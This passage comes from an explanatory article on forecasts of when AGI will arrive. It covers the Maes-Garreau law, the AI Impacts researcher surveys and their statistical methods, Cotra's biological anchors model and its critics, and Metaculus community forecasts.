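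He and Sotala also noted that 15 predictions that had already failed showed the same clustering. Only predictions whose dates had passed by 2012 could have failed, so these had to be old or short-range. Their resemblance to newer predictions is therefore weak evidence that the newer ones will fail too.

The joke is partly true of forecasters as a group. AI Impacts found that predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waits, so the predicted dates moved later as time passed. The six predictions from before 1980 are an exception. All of them gave a shorter wait than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1.6% of the time.

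In a larger poll from the same period, the AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists in 1972 when computers would show adult human intelligence. Their median answer was 50 years, which gives a different impression of the early field. The later polls don't fit the joke well either. The median wait was 31 years at AGI-09 and 39 years at Oxford, and only the median from Kruel's interviews, about 24 years, fell inside the range.

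The best-known individual forecasters also did not keep postponing AGI. In both 1999 and 2009, Legg considered 2025 the most likely year, so his forecast went from 26 years away to 16.

### Do forecasters expect AI just before they die?

The Maes-Garreau law began with a 1993 talk by Pattie Maes, a researcher at MIT. As Brooks later described it, she compared the dates by which people expected to upload their minds into computers with the years they would turn 70, and found that they matched. Maes did not keep the data. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of *Wired* collected new predictions for *The Maes-Garreau Point*, a post on his blog The Technium, and proposed that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime.

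Kelly's law is weaker than the popular version, in which predicted dates cluster just before the forecaster's death. Even so, his chart barely supports it. Only half of the people on the chart predicted the Singularity within their lifetimes, even though Kelly assumed they would live to 100. Some entries were also wrong or misleading. He listed Bostrom as predicting 2004, although Bostrom had spread his probability over the whole century and beyond, and he gave Yudkowsky's date as 2005, which was the early end of a range.

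Armstrong and Sotala tested the popular version on 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy. Twelve of these, or 22%, fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from 30 years before death to 30 years after, about nine would have fallen in that ten-year window, so twelve is only weak evidence of clustering.

AI Impacts used the forecasters' ages instead. If people chose dates near the end of their lives, a 30-year-old should predict a wait of about 50 years and a 60-year-old a wait of about 20. The correlation between age and predicted wait was −0.017, which is practically zero.

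These tests don't show that Maes was wrong about the people she studied. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that uploading might save a person from death directly, while human-level AI would not obviously do so. People who hoped to survive by uploading therefore had a stronger motive to expect it within their lifetimes.

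## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

The small polls before 2014 drew heavily on people who had chosen to work on AGI. Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed a much broader group, researchers who recently published on any subject at leading AI conferences. In both 2016 and 2022, their combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by about 2060, later than the median of any of the four polls from 2009 to 2013. The 2023 forecast was earlier, at 2047, but when the same survey asked about occupations instead of tasks, the date for a 50% chance was 2116. Because those two answers are 69 years apart, the surveys are better evidence that forecasts moved earlier than they are for either date.

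### The dates

| Survey | People who took it | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

Between 2016 and 2022, the 50% date for HLMI moved only one year earlier, even though GPT-3 was released in 2020. The wait shrank from 45 years to 38 mainly because time had passed. The 50% date for FAOL moved 26 years later, but only 97 people answered that question in 2016, so chance may explain much of the change.

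A separate team, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, found much the same in 2019. Their paper, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), reported a 50% date of 2060 for machines that can do every or almost every human task. Among the 49 people who had also answered in 2016, the date moved from 2062 to 2076. The sample is small, and people who agree to a second survey may be unusual. But the comparison follows the same people, so a change in who answered can't explain the shift, as it could in the LessWrong surveys. It gives no sign that researchers were moving towards earlier dates before GPT-3.

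The 2022 survey took place a few months before ChatGPT came out, and the next one in October 2023, after GPT-4. Over the fourteen months between them, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance moved 13 years earlier for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 48 years earlier for full automation of labor (FAOL). Grace and colleagues tested the FAOL change among respondents who had been given probabilities and asked for years, and found it too large to attribute to chance.

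The population surveyed also changed. The first two surveys went to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and the third added authors from three more conferences and a journal. This probably made little difference, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample held very similar opinions to the rest. Years of experience and number of citations had no significant effect on HLMI dates, but respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else. A larger share of these respondents would bring the combined date closer, but even a change from none to all would not produce a fall of 13 years.

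Only 15% of the researchers contacted in 2023 took part. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like this may over-represent people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. Grace and colleagues tried to limit this by keeping the invitation vague about the subject and offering everyone $50, and their checks found no large bias. A bias that stayed constant across surveys would affect the dates more than the change between them.

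The fall is harder to reconcile with the researchers' forecasts for narrower tasks, such as folding laundry. Across the 32 tasks included in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the 50% dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 moved later. Most of the tasks were already less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move, but the change was probably smaller even in proportion. Thirteen years was about a third of the remaining wait for HLMI, while one year is about a tenth of a ten-year wait. ChatGPT and GPT-4 seem to have changed researchers' general sense of how far AI had to go more than their estimates for particular tasks.

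AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024. Its summary, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, has "sooner than we thought" in its title but gives no dates for HLMI or FAOL, so the series of comparable forecasts ends in 2023.

### From three answers to one curve

These dates come from a curve that respondents don't see. The survey gives half of them three probabilities, 10%, 50% and 90%, and asks how many years it will take to reach each one. It gives the other half three periods, which for HLMI are 10, 20 and 40 years, and asks how likely HLMI is within each. Each respondent therefore supplies three pairs of a year and a probability.

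The gamma distribution that Grace and colleagues fit to these pairs has, at *t* years after the survey, the density

*f*(*t*) = *t*^(*k*−1) e^(−*t*/*θ*) / (Γ(*k*) *θ*^*k*)

where *k* sets the shape of the curve, *θ* stretches it along the time axis, and Γ(*k*) is a constant that makes the total probability equal one. The area under this density up to year *t* is *F*(*t*), the chance that HLMI has arrived by then. A program chooses *k* and *θ* to make the squared gaps between *F* and the person's three stated probabilities as small as possible. Finally, Grace and colleagues average the curves of all *N* respondents at each year:

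*F̄*(*t*) = (*F*₁(*t*) + *F*₂(*t*) + … + *F*ₙ(*t*)) / *N*

The published 50% date is the year in which this average reaches one half.

Each of these steps involves a choice. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data with different choices to see which ones affected the results.

The gamma curve misrepresented some respondents' answers, but this had little effect on the combined forecast. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot pass through three points. One respondent gave a 90% chance of arrival within 150 years, and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Squared error encourages such misfits because it treats a gap of five percentage points as equally bad at 50% and at 99%, although the second is a far larger change in the odds. Adamczewski tried a measure of error that penalises such misfits properly, and then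 a more flexible family of curves that pass through all three points. Neither changed the combined forecast much, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable.

How the answers are combined matters more. Averaging the years gives useless results, as it did for the LessWrong surveys. Grace and colleagues recorded "never" as 100 million years, and the mean answer for a 50% chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years. A good reason to average probabilities instead is that they can't exceed 100%, so extreme answers can't inflate the mean in this way.

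However, an average of probabilities barely changes when a small chance is replaced by a tiny one. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the mean is 5.5%. If the second says 0.1%, the mean is still about 5%. Some statisticians prefer to take the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 3.2% in the first case and 1.0% in the second. Adamczewski could not do this with the survey because many people had answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer determines the result regardless of the others.

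He used the median probability at each year instead. The median curve starts lower than the mean curve and ends higher. In the early years, a minority of respondents who expect automation soon pull the mean up, and in the late years, a minority who doubt it will ever happen hold the mean down. The effect is largest for FAOL. For 2080 and 2100, the answers form two clusters, near 0% and near 100%, and the mean lies between them, where there are few answers.

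| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI only, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL only, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL pooled, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The first two rows follow the published method, although Adamczewski's 50% date for FAOL is six years earlier than the published one. The third row is his own best guess. Almost all of the difference between 2047 and 2073 comes from pooling the two questions with equal weight. When he kept the questions separate and changed only the curves and the averaging, each 50% date stayed close to the published one. The choice between mean and median mostly affects the ends of the forecast, including the 80% date of 2843, which is due to a minority of skeptical respondents.

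Adamczewski argues for pooling because he considers HLMI and FAOL nearly the same event in different words, and expects readers to remember only one number whatever the survey's organisers do. Of 20 articles he looked at that cited the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both dates, and 13 gave neither. Readers who got a date from these articles would mostly have seen only 2047 for HLMI, unaware that the same survey had also produced 2116 for FAOL.

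Pooling is still open to objection. If respondents understood the two questions as different events, 2073 is a forecast of neither. Adamczewski was only moderately confident that pooling was an improvement, and had very low confidence that the median was better than the mean. Some of that caution disappeared when others passed the result on. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum presented it under the title *Experts’ AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*

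His analysis also measures how much the researchers disagreed. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% that all tasks or occupations would be automated by 2048, and from 25% to 100% that they would be by 2103. The researchers don't seem to have known how much they disagreed. When Grace and colleagues asked people how far their views on the timing of HLMI differed from the typical AI researcher's, only 10% answered "a lot".

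### How the wording moves the date

In October 2023, the combined forecast put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) about 23 years away and full automation of labor (FAOL) about 92, although by the survey's definitions FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. The survey assigned people to the questions at random, so this gap of roughly 69 years cannot come from asking optimists about tasks and pessimists about occupations. The gap was also large in earlier surveys, at 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

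Grace and colleagues offer several explanations without choosing between them. One is that only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so respondents who feared a war or a collapse could have given later dates for FAOL. This can't explain the whole gap. The combined forecast gave FAOL a 20% chance of arriving by 2051 and HLMI more than 50%. For disruption alone to account for that difference, respondents would have to see at least a 60% chance of a disaster stopping automation by mid-century.

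People may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks". The answers to other questions count against this as the main cause, because respondents did not generally expect physical jobs to be out of AI's reach until the next century. They expected AI to be able to install the electrical wiring in a new home within 17 years, sooner than they expected HLMI. In the version of the survey that specified the years, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that machines could replace retail salespeople by 2043.

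Third, some respondents may have misread FAOL as requiring adoption, which would add decades to the forecast of anyone who expects employers to move slowly or the law to protect certain professions. The survey has no follow-up question to show how many did.

The order of the questions may have mattered more. Before giving a date for FAOL, people forecast when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, then named an occupation that would be among the last automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind when they reached the main question, whereas nobody asked the HLMI group to think of one. If this explains the gap, the HLMI date may be too early because people forgot the difficult cases, or the FAOL date may be too late because they dwelt on one. AI Impacts could measure the effect by asking half of a future HLMI group to name the hardest task first.

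The researchers may also have misjudged which occupations would be automated last. Their most common answers fell under "computer and mathematical" work, with 91 mentions, ahead of the sciences with 77 and healthcare with 56. Many expected jobs like their own to survive longest, but mathematics has since been among the fields where AI advanced fastest.

Wording also affected answers within the HLMI question. People given fixed probabilities produced a combined 50% date 17 years away, while those given fixed years produced one 34 years away. The raw answers differed in the same way. Respondents asked for the year with a 50% chance gave a median of 20 years, but those asked for the chance within 20 years gave a median of 30%. Earlier surveys had the same pattern. Grace and colleagues do not know which version is more accurate, so they give them equal weight, which puts the combined forecast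 of 2047 between the two results.

A writer could thus quote an even chance by about 2040, 2047, 2057, 2073 or 2116 from answers given in a single month of 2023, each with some justification. Averages of many rough guesses are often surprisingly accurate, and Grace and colleagues cite this in the survey's defence. But averaging works when individual errors cancel out. An error caused by the wording shifts everyone's answers in the same direction, so a larger sample doesn't remove it.

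The fall between 2022 and 2023 is more reliable because both surveys used the same questions in the same formats. Even the longer of the two HLMI estimates in 2023, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 estimate of 37 years. Researchers did come to expect HLMI sooner, but their answers are much less informative about when it will arrive.

### Milestones checked against events

HLMI forecasts can't yet be used to judge forecasters' accuracy. HLMI hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, but respondents to the 2016 survey had given it only a 10% chance of arriving by then. The narrower tasks are a better test. The 2023 survey covered 39 of them, with about 250 forecasts for each. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could get AI to do it in less than a year, if it chose to.

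In 2023, Scott Alexander compared the surveys' milestone forecasts with events and found that respondents in 2022 had given future dates for things AI had already done. This seems to seriously undermine their forecasts for dates like 2060, since they didn't know what AI could already do.

Part of the problem lies in the survey. AI Impacts retained every task from the 2016 list, including any it might consider finished, to keep the results comparable. A gamma distribution starts at zero on the day of the survey, so a combined date can never fall in the past. Respondents who were given fixed years also could not say that a task was already done. The shortest period on their form was ten years, so the strongest answer they could give was 100% within that time. A task that respondents thought was already done could therefore appear in the results as a year or two away.

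They are less able to explain a date many years ahead. Some respondents may have held the tasks to a strict standard. A system that occasionally makes glaring mistakes may not count as translating as well as a fluent amateur for "most types of text" and most popular languages. Other respondents probably didn't know what systems could already do. Each person answered questions about only four tasks, many of which must have been outside their own speciality, and a researcher who works on robot arms may not have followed the latest results in translation.

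The largest miss so far was in mathematics. One of the 39 tasks was to solve a problem from a list of long-unsolved ones, such as the Millennium Prize problems, without further human help. In 2023 researchers thought this was 27 years away, the longest wait for any task. They were no more optimistic in December 2024, when the median answer was about 2054, according to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In September 2026, about 28 years before that date, OpenAI published an AI's solution to the Millennium problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

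The survey's definition makes the forecast error slightly larger. A task counts as feasible when a leading laboratory *could* do it within a year, so a solution published in September 2026 suggests that the task may already have been feasible in late 2025, less than a year after the researchers answered. Many other forecasters also underestimated progress on the task. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had given it only a 7% chance of being solved by the end of 2027.

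The researchers misjudged the order in which AI would master tasks, as well as the speed. In 2023 they expected AI to solve a famous open problem ten years after it could wire a house, and eight years after it could carry out a machine-learning study and write it up for a leading conference. By October 2026, according to Todd, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, while none of the six models in Epoch AI's November tests met the standard Epoch sets for employees. A miss of decades on one task therefore gives little idea of how early AI will master the others, and because HLMI requires all of them, its date isn't necessarily decades too late as well.

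## The biological anchors model of 2020

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, published a calculation that stated all its assumptions, so readers could change any they disagreed with and see how the forecast moved. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys, by contrast, had not had to justify their dates. Cotra's calculation gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050. By 2022 she had moved her own median to 2040, and by 2026 the original date looked about twenty years too late. Most of the error came from her estimate of how fast algorithms improve, the input she had studied least.

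Cotra estimated how many operations (single additions or multiplications) it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. She then projected how much training the biggest spender could afford in each later year, and found when that would be enough. Her threshold for "transformative" was a tenfold acceleration in economic growth, which she described in an interview for AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021) as a world economy that doubles every two and a half years. The model forecasts when someone could first afford the training, so the faster growth might come some years later.

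### The six anchors

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) uses biology to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative model. Cotra could not measure this directly because nobody had trained such a model, but biology had already produced general intelligence.

Three of her six anchors start from the brain. She put the human brain at about 10^15 operations per second and assumed that a transformative model would need ten times as many, because engineers' designs were probably less efficient than evolution's. Existing neural networks have a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. From this ratio she got about 3 × 10^14 parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The requirement is then

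training operations = *F* × *H* × *K* *P*^*α*

*F* is the number of operations the model performs per second of thinking at human speed, and *P* is the number of parameters. *K* *P*^*α* is the number of training examples a model of that size needs. Cotra took *α* to be about 0.8, so a model with ten times the parameters needs about six times the examples.

*H* is the effective horizon length, roughly how many seconds of experience the model needs to get feedback on how well it did. A model that predicts the next word gets feedback after about a second, while one learning to master a new profession might have to work for months. Cotra called this her biggest source of uncertainty and split the possibilities into short, medium and long horizons, with medians of 32 seconds, about nine hours and about a year. At nine hours, each example takes about 3 × 10^20 operations, and her median requirement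 of 3 × 10^34 operations implies roughly 10^14 examples.

The genome anchor keeps the brain's speed but uses only 7.5 × 10^8 parameters, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains, and researchers might do the same. Cotra doubted that they could do this soon, and assumed that each example would still take years of experience.

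For the lifetime anchor, she multiplied the brain's 10^15 operations per second by a billion seconds, about 32 years, to get 10^24 operations. She then increased this a thousandfold, largely because neural networks learn from far more experience than people do. For example, a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's training text.

The evolution anchor is the total computation in all animal brains since the first neurons. Tiny animals make up much of this total, so Cotra assumed a population of 10^21 creatures with the nervous system of a nematode worm. This population would have performed 10^41 operations over 10^16 seconds, at 10^4 operations per second per creature.

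Cotra also lowered the probability of any compute requirement that companies could already afford, since one of them would probably have met it and made a fortune. She ruled out requirements below 10^23 operations and reduced the probability of those up to 10^27, which raised the lifetime anchor's median from 10^27 to 10^28.

| Anchor | Median requirement (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 10^28 | 5% |
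| Brain, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Brain, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Brain, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| More than any anchor | — | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's own judgements. She favoured the medium horizon because a model trained on tasks lasting hours or days could do much more valuable work than one trained on tasks lasting seconds, and because developers would probably find ways to avoid training on year-long tasks. For the last row, she assumed that transformative AI would not arrive this century.

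Each anchor covers a wide range of possible requirements around its median. Scott Alexander's blog post *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) summarised the combined result as a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

### A worked example

Cotra assumed that the number of operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years as hardware improved, that better algorithms would halve the computation required every two to three years, and that developers would spend more on their largest training runs. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander puts the combined growth in effective computation at 3.6 times a year. Effective computation is the number of operations, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Algorithms contribute a factor of 1.3, which leaves about 2.8 for hardware and spending.

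GPT-3 took about 10^23 operations to train in mid-2020. The medium-horizon anchor requires 3 × 10^34, which is 3 × 10^11 times as many. At constant growth, the wait is

log(3 × 10^11) / log(3.6) ≈ 11.5 / 0.556 ≈ 20.6 years,

so the crossing comes in 2041.

The measured rates are much higher. Alexander takes them from a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who used Epoch AI data. Raw computation grew by a factor of about 3.6 a year (by coincidence, the same figure as the old forecast for everything combined), and algorithms improved by a factor of 3.0. Together they give a factor of 10.7 a year, which shortens the wait to about 11.1 years and moves the crossing to 2031.

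| Anchor | Crossing at the 2020 rates | Crossing at the measured rates |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime | 2029 | 2025 |
| Brain, short horizon | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 2039 | 2030 |
| Brain, medium horizon | 2041 | 2031 |
| Brain, long horizon | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 2052 | 2038 |

The rate of algorithmic progress accounts for most of the change. Correcting only that rate moves the medium-horizon date from 2041 to 2033, while correcting only raw computation moves it to 2037. The measured rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* estimates it at a factor of about 4.5 a year, which would bring the date forward again, but only to about 2030.

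The example gives an earlier date, 2041, than Cotra's overall median of 2052 mainly because it holds growth constant. At her 2020 hardware prices and trend, the training run of 2041 would cost about $4 trillion. She expected spending to slow down long before that, and in 2022 she still pictured runs costing tens of billions of dollars in the 2040s or 2050s. At the measured rates, the run of 2031 would cost about $65 billion on the same price assumptions. Faster algorithms reduce the compute needed and also bring the crossing forward to a time when developers may still be able to raise their spending quickly.

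Crox recalculated the forecast using Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the possibility that AI would speed up AI research. Davidson's median was 2043. With the measured rates, Crox got 2030.

### Cotra's later dates

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra gave transformative AI a 35% chance by 2036, up from 15% in 2020, and moved her median to 2040. Her most important reason was that she now thought a less capable model would be enough. She had previously pictured a model that could do almost everything a remote worker can do, scientific research in particular. Now she thought the model would only need to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems could quickly take over the rest of science.

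That change also made short horizons more plausible. Cotra had favored long horizons partly because she thought a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person. An AI that wrote code for AI research could do without this ability, since developers had vast amounts of code to train it on and could test its work quickly. She also expected rising investment and AI's help with research to make hardware and algorithms improve faster than their past trends. Deep learning had not stalled in the meantime, and AI systems had reached some benchmarks sooner than forecasters expected. Finally, she had underestimated how much computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor of nearly ten, though correcting this shortens the timeline in the worked example by less than two years.

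The Chinchilla paper of 2022 pushed Cotra the other way, toward later dates. It showed that developers got more from a given amount of computation if they trained smaller models on more data. Cotra had fixed the size of her network by comparison with the brain, so in her forecast the finding meant more data and a higher cost. A commenter objected that a more efficient training method can't make AI harder to build when the old method still works. The objection seems right unless AGI needs a network of about the brain's size, and the forecast's only basis for that is the analogy.

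A reader of the update pointed out that Cotra had assumed algorithmic efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, when her main source had found 16 months and newer data suggested about one year. She had not listed this faster measured rate among her reasons. She was more worried about social pressure. She had constantly heard that her timelines were too long and almost never that they were too short, though she thought most economists and machine-learning researchers would have said they were too short.

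Cotra has since given a median of 2031 or 2032, with a 25% chance by 2028, for a milestone weaker than transformative AI. In January 2026, on her blog Planned Obsolescence, she gave a 10% chance of near-full automation of AI research by the end of the year and a 5% chance of AI that outperforms top human experts. By March, after the jump in time horizons that made her other forecasts look too cautious, she still thought 10% was about right for full automation of AI research, but she considered it much more likely within three to five years.

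### Yudkowsky's objection

Yudkowsky thought no calculation of this kind could work. *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) begins with the roboticist Hans Moravec, who estimated in 1988 that the brain performs 10^13 operations per second. Moravec predicted that supercomputers would match it around 2010 and that strong AI would arrive at about the same time. The hardware arrived in 2008 without strong AI. Someone later proposed counting the computation that evolution had used to produce the brain, instead of what it takes to run one, and got roughly 10^43 operations. Yudkowsky thought Cotra had merely chosen another biological quantity.

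Yudkowsky argued that brains and computers use resources too differently for such comparisons. The brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would forecast AGI by asking when engineers could supply a computer with 20 watts. The date depends on how much hardware is available, how much researchers know, and how much hardware AGI requires at each level of knowledge, and only the first can be charted reliably. Since knowledge accumulates, an estimate of the required hardware based on current methods will predictably be too high, so a forecaster shouldn't treat it as a median. He also cited Charles Platt's version of the old joke that AI forecasts always predict a wait of thirty years, as Cotra's 2020 forecast of 2050 did.

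The historical part of this case rests on little evidence. By 2021, Moravec's date and one that Yudkowsky had given as a teenager had passed, but Kurzweil's 2029 had not. Moravec's date was too early, whereas Yudkowsky suspected that Cotra's was too late, so the record doesn't show which way to correct such forecasts. Being thirty years away doesn't make the 2050 forecast wrong either. The comparison with electric power is a better argument, but computation is more closely connected to ability than power is, because AI systems have improved fairly predictably as developers used more computation to train them.

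Yudkowsky's point about knowledge has held up best. He wrote that if better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a task only once every two to three years, someone using the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program, with only 8 to 16 times its computing power. He found that absurd and meant it as an objection to the whole approach, but it was also good evidence that Cotra had assumed too slow a rate of algorithmic progress.

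Karnofsky, who worked with Cotra, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021) that most of the critique addressed assumptions she had not made. The report does not predict that developers will build transformative AI by the route in the calculation. He accepted that the model would not change the minds of people who expected AI sooner for other reasons. In an earlier essay, *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he had defended the method as a way to set limits on the date. If a brute-force approach would be affordable this century, AI probably won't take much longer than that, and a cleverer approach could arrive earlier.

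On that reading, an early arrival would not count against the model. But Cotra wrote in 2022 that the model's results had been close to her overall view in 2020, so she had been using them as a forecast as well as a limit. The limit isn't completely secure either. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that evolution needed a world for its animals to live in, and that simulating one might take more computation than simulating their brains. Cotra thought simulating the brains would probably take most of the computation.

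### Objections to the numbers

Other critics accepted the general approach but disputed the details. The economist David Roodman reviewed a draft in April 2020, and *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors* reports that his main objection was to its "ecumenical" mixing of anchors. Cotra treated the anchors as rival hypotheses, so averaging them leaves a range as wide as their disagreement. If they were noisy measurements of one quantity, standard statistical methods would give more weight to the precise ones and produce a narrower estimate. The anchors seem more like rival hypotheses, since the lifetime and evolution anchors are thirteen orders of magnitude apart and can't both be nearly right.

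Matthew Barnett argued that the computing power a dollar buys had recently been growing more slowly, doubling about every 3.5 years. Karnofsky replied in *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, on his blog Cold Takes, that Cotra had already tried this rate in a conservative version of the model, which also capped how far hardware could improve and still gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by 2100.

Professional forecasters would also have moved the date later. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a tournament in which superforecasters predicted several of the model's inputs. They expected more expensive hardware and lower spending than Cotra did, but faster algorithmic progress. With their numbers, the model gives only a 35% chance by 2070 and 60% by 2100. Their forecast of algorithmic progress corrected the input that most needed it, but they offset that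 improvement by being too pessimistic about hardware prices and spending, which Cotra had nearly right.

Marius Hobbhahn, who later led the safety group Apollo Research, argued instead for an earlier date. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), he changed the model's inputs, including the one for algorithms, and got a median of 2030 or earlier for AGI. He had two more years of data than Cotra, but so did the superforecasters in their 2022 tournament.

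The blogger Nostalgebraist had complained that the model was mostly a restatement of the assumption that computing would keep getting cheaper. He added, almost in passing, that Cotra's forecast for algorithms rested on a single paper about image classifiers. Alexander thinks the main complaint is mistaken, but that the forecast for algorithms turned out to be the input that mattered most.

### What held up and what failed

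According to Alexander's review, Cotra came close on spending and the price of computation, and so roughly foresaw the boom in data centres. She didn't account for training runs getting longer, which explains much of the difference between her 2.8 and the measured 3.6. She was furthest off on algorithms, which she expected to improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%.

Cotra's main source had measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, or by half every 16 months. Cotra slowed this to a halving every two or three years because researchers could work directly on that benchmark but not yet on transformative AI. She also warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends." Her adjustment accounts for only part of the error. Without it, the worked example crosses in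 2037 instead of 2041, still four years later than with the measured rate for algorithms. The rest came from the choice of task. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and later research found that the apparent rate can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks.

The error came mostly from the parameters, since the same arithmetic with measured rates gives a date near 2030. This doesn't prove that the method works, because nobody has trained a transformative model and the true requirement could be far from 3 × 10^34 FLOP. Other forecasters now also expect transformative AI around 2030, but they could be wrong too.

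At the 2020 rates, someone who trusted the short horizon would have forecast 2034, and someone who trusted the long one would have forecast 2047. This 13-year gap is larger than the effect of correcting the growth rates. Alexander thinks the choice of anchor matters little, because the high and low ones cancel out and the medium horizon alone gives nearly the same answer, but that is true only because Cotra's weights happened to balance.

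He also concludes from METR's time horizons that the short-horizon anchor is already wrong, since AI can do tasks that take people hours and is not yet transformative. But METR measures the length of the tasks an AI can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the length of experience in each training example. A model trained mostly on predicting the next word may still learn to do a day's work, which was the hope behind the short-horizon anchor. At the measured growth rates, developers won't reach that anchor's median of 10^31 until 2028, so the evidence doesn't yet rule it out.

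Yudkowsky's broader prediction, that a new paradigm would make calculations like Cotra's irrelevant, has had mixed results. Alexander finds that no such paradigm had appeared by early 2026. But a threefold gain in efficiency every year reflects a great deal of new knowledge, and the distinction between better algorithms and a new paradigm is partly a matter of definition. The biological part of Cotra's model can be replaced. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* keeps the projections of spending, hardware and algorithms but estimates the computing requirement without using biology, and it too gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050.

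The method itself had one flaw. Cotra used a wide range for the requirement but a single fixed path for each growth rate, and Hobbhahn warned in 2022 that this made the model overconfident. It gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those typically forecast in 2026. If she had allowed algorithms to improve by 1.3 to 3 times a year, the medium-horizon anchor alone would have given dates from 2033 to 2041. Readers could then have seen how much the forecast depended on the rate of algorithmic improvement, which was the number she had researched least.

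## Forecasting platforms, tournaments and panels

The superforecasters whose numbers Hadshar put into Cotra's model had mostly proved their accuracy on geopolitics. So far their skill has carried over poorly to AI, which makes them less reliable guides to when AGI will arrive than their record would suggest. In October 2022 their median date for an AI that passes four tests was 2060, while users of the website Metaculus expected similar feats between 2028 and 2040. The superforecasters also underestimated AI on all four benchmarks that the tournament's organisers have scored.

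### Metaculus

Anyone can enter a forecast on Metaculus and revise it later, and the site combines the entries into a community median. When people quote "the Metaculus AGI date", they usually mean the median for one of two questions. The first, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), dates from January 2020 and covers a fairly modest system. The second, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (Barnett, 2020), dates from that August and covers a more capable one.

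| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2051 | about 2070 |
| 31 October 2022 | 2028 | 2040 |
| July 2023 | January 2026 | — |
| February 2025 | — | April 2030 |
| End of October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| Second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |
| Early December 2026 | — | April 2030 |

The first row is approximate. Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) put the weakly general date about 25 years earlier than it had been in early 2020, and Sarma and colleagues describe the Metaculus questions as starting around 50 years away. The 2022 dates come from Hadshar, in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*

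Almost all of the fall in Metaculus's date for weakly general AI came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so its users seem to have reacted to earlier systems. The researchers in the AI Impacts surveys brought their HLMI date forward only after the release.

Since 2023 the dates have moved in both directions. In July 2023, Metaculus's median forecast for weakly general AI was January 2026, but that month passed without Metaculus resolving the question. The median for general AI moved from April 2030 to 2033 and back, so in December 2026 it was within two weeks of its value 22 months earlier.

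Metaculus users' expectations changed even though their median date barely moved. In February 2025 their forecasts gave a 25% chance of general AI by October 2026, 50% by April 2030 and 75% by April 2038. October 2026 then passed without it. Forecasters who had learnt nothing else should have removed the 25% assigned to dates up to then and split the remaining 75% in half, which would have put the new median at the old 62.5% point, around 2034. The actual median was about four years earlier, so users as a group took the intervening news as a sign of faster progress, unless different people were forecasting by then.

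### What would settle the questions

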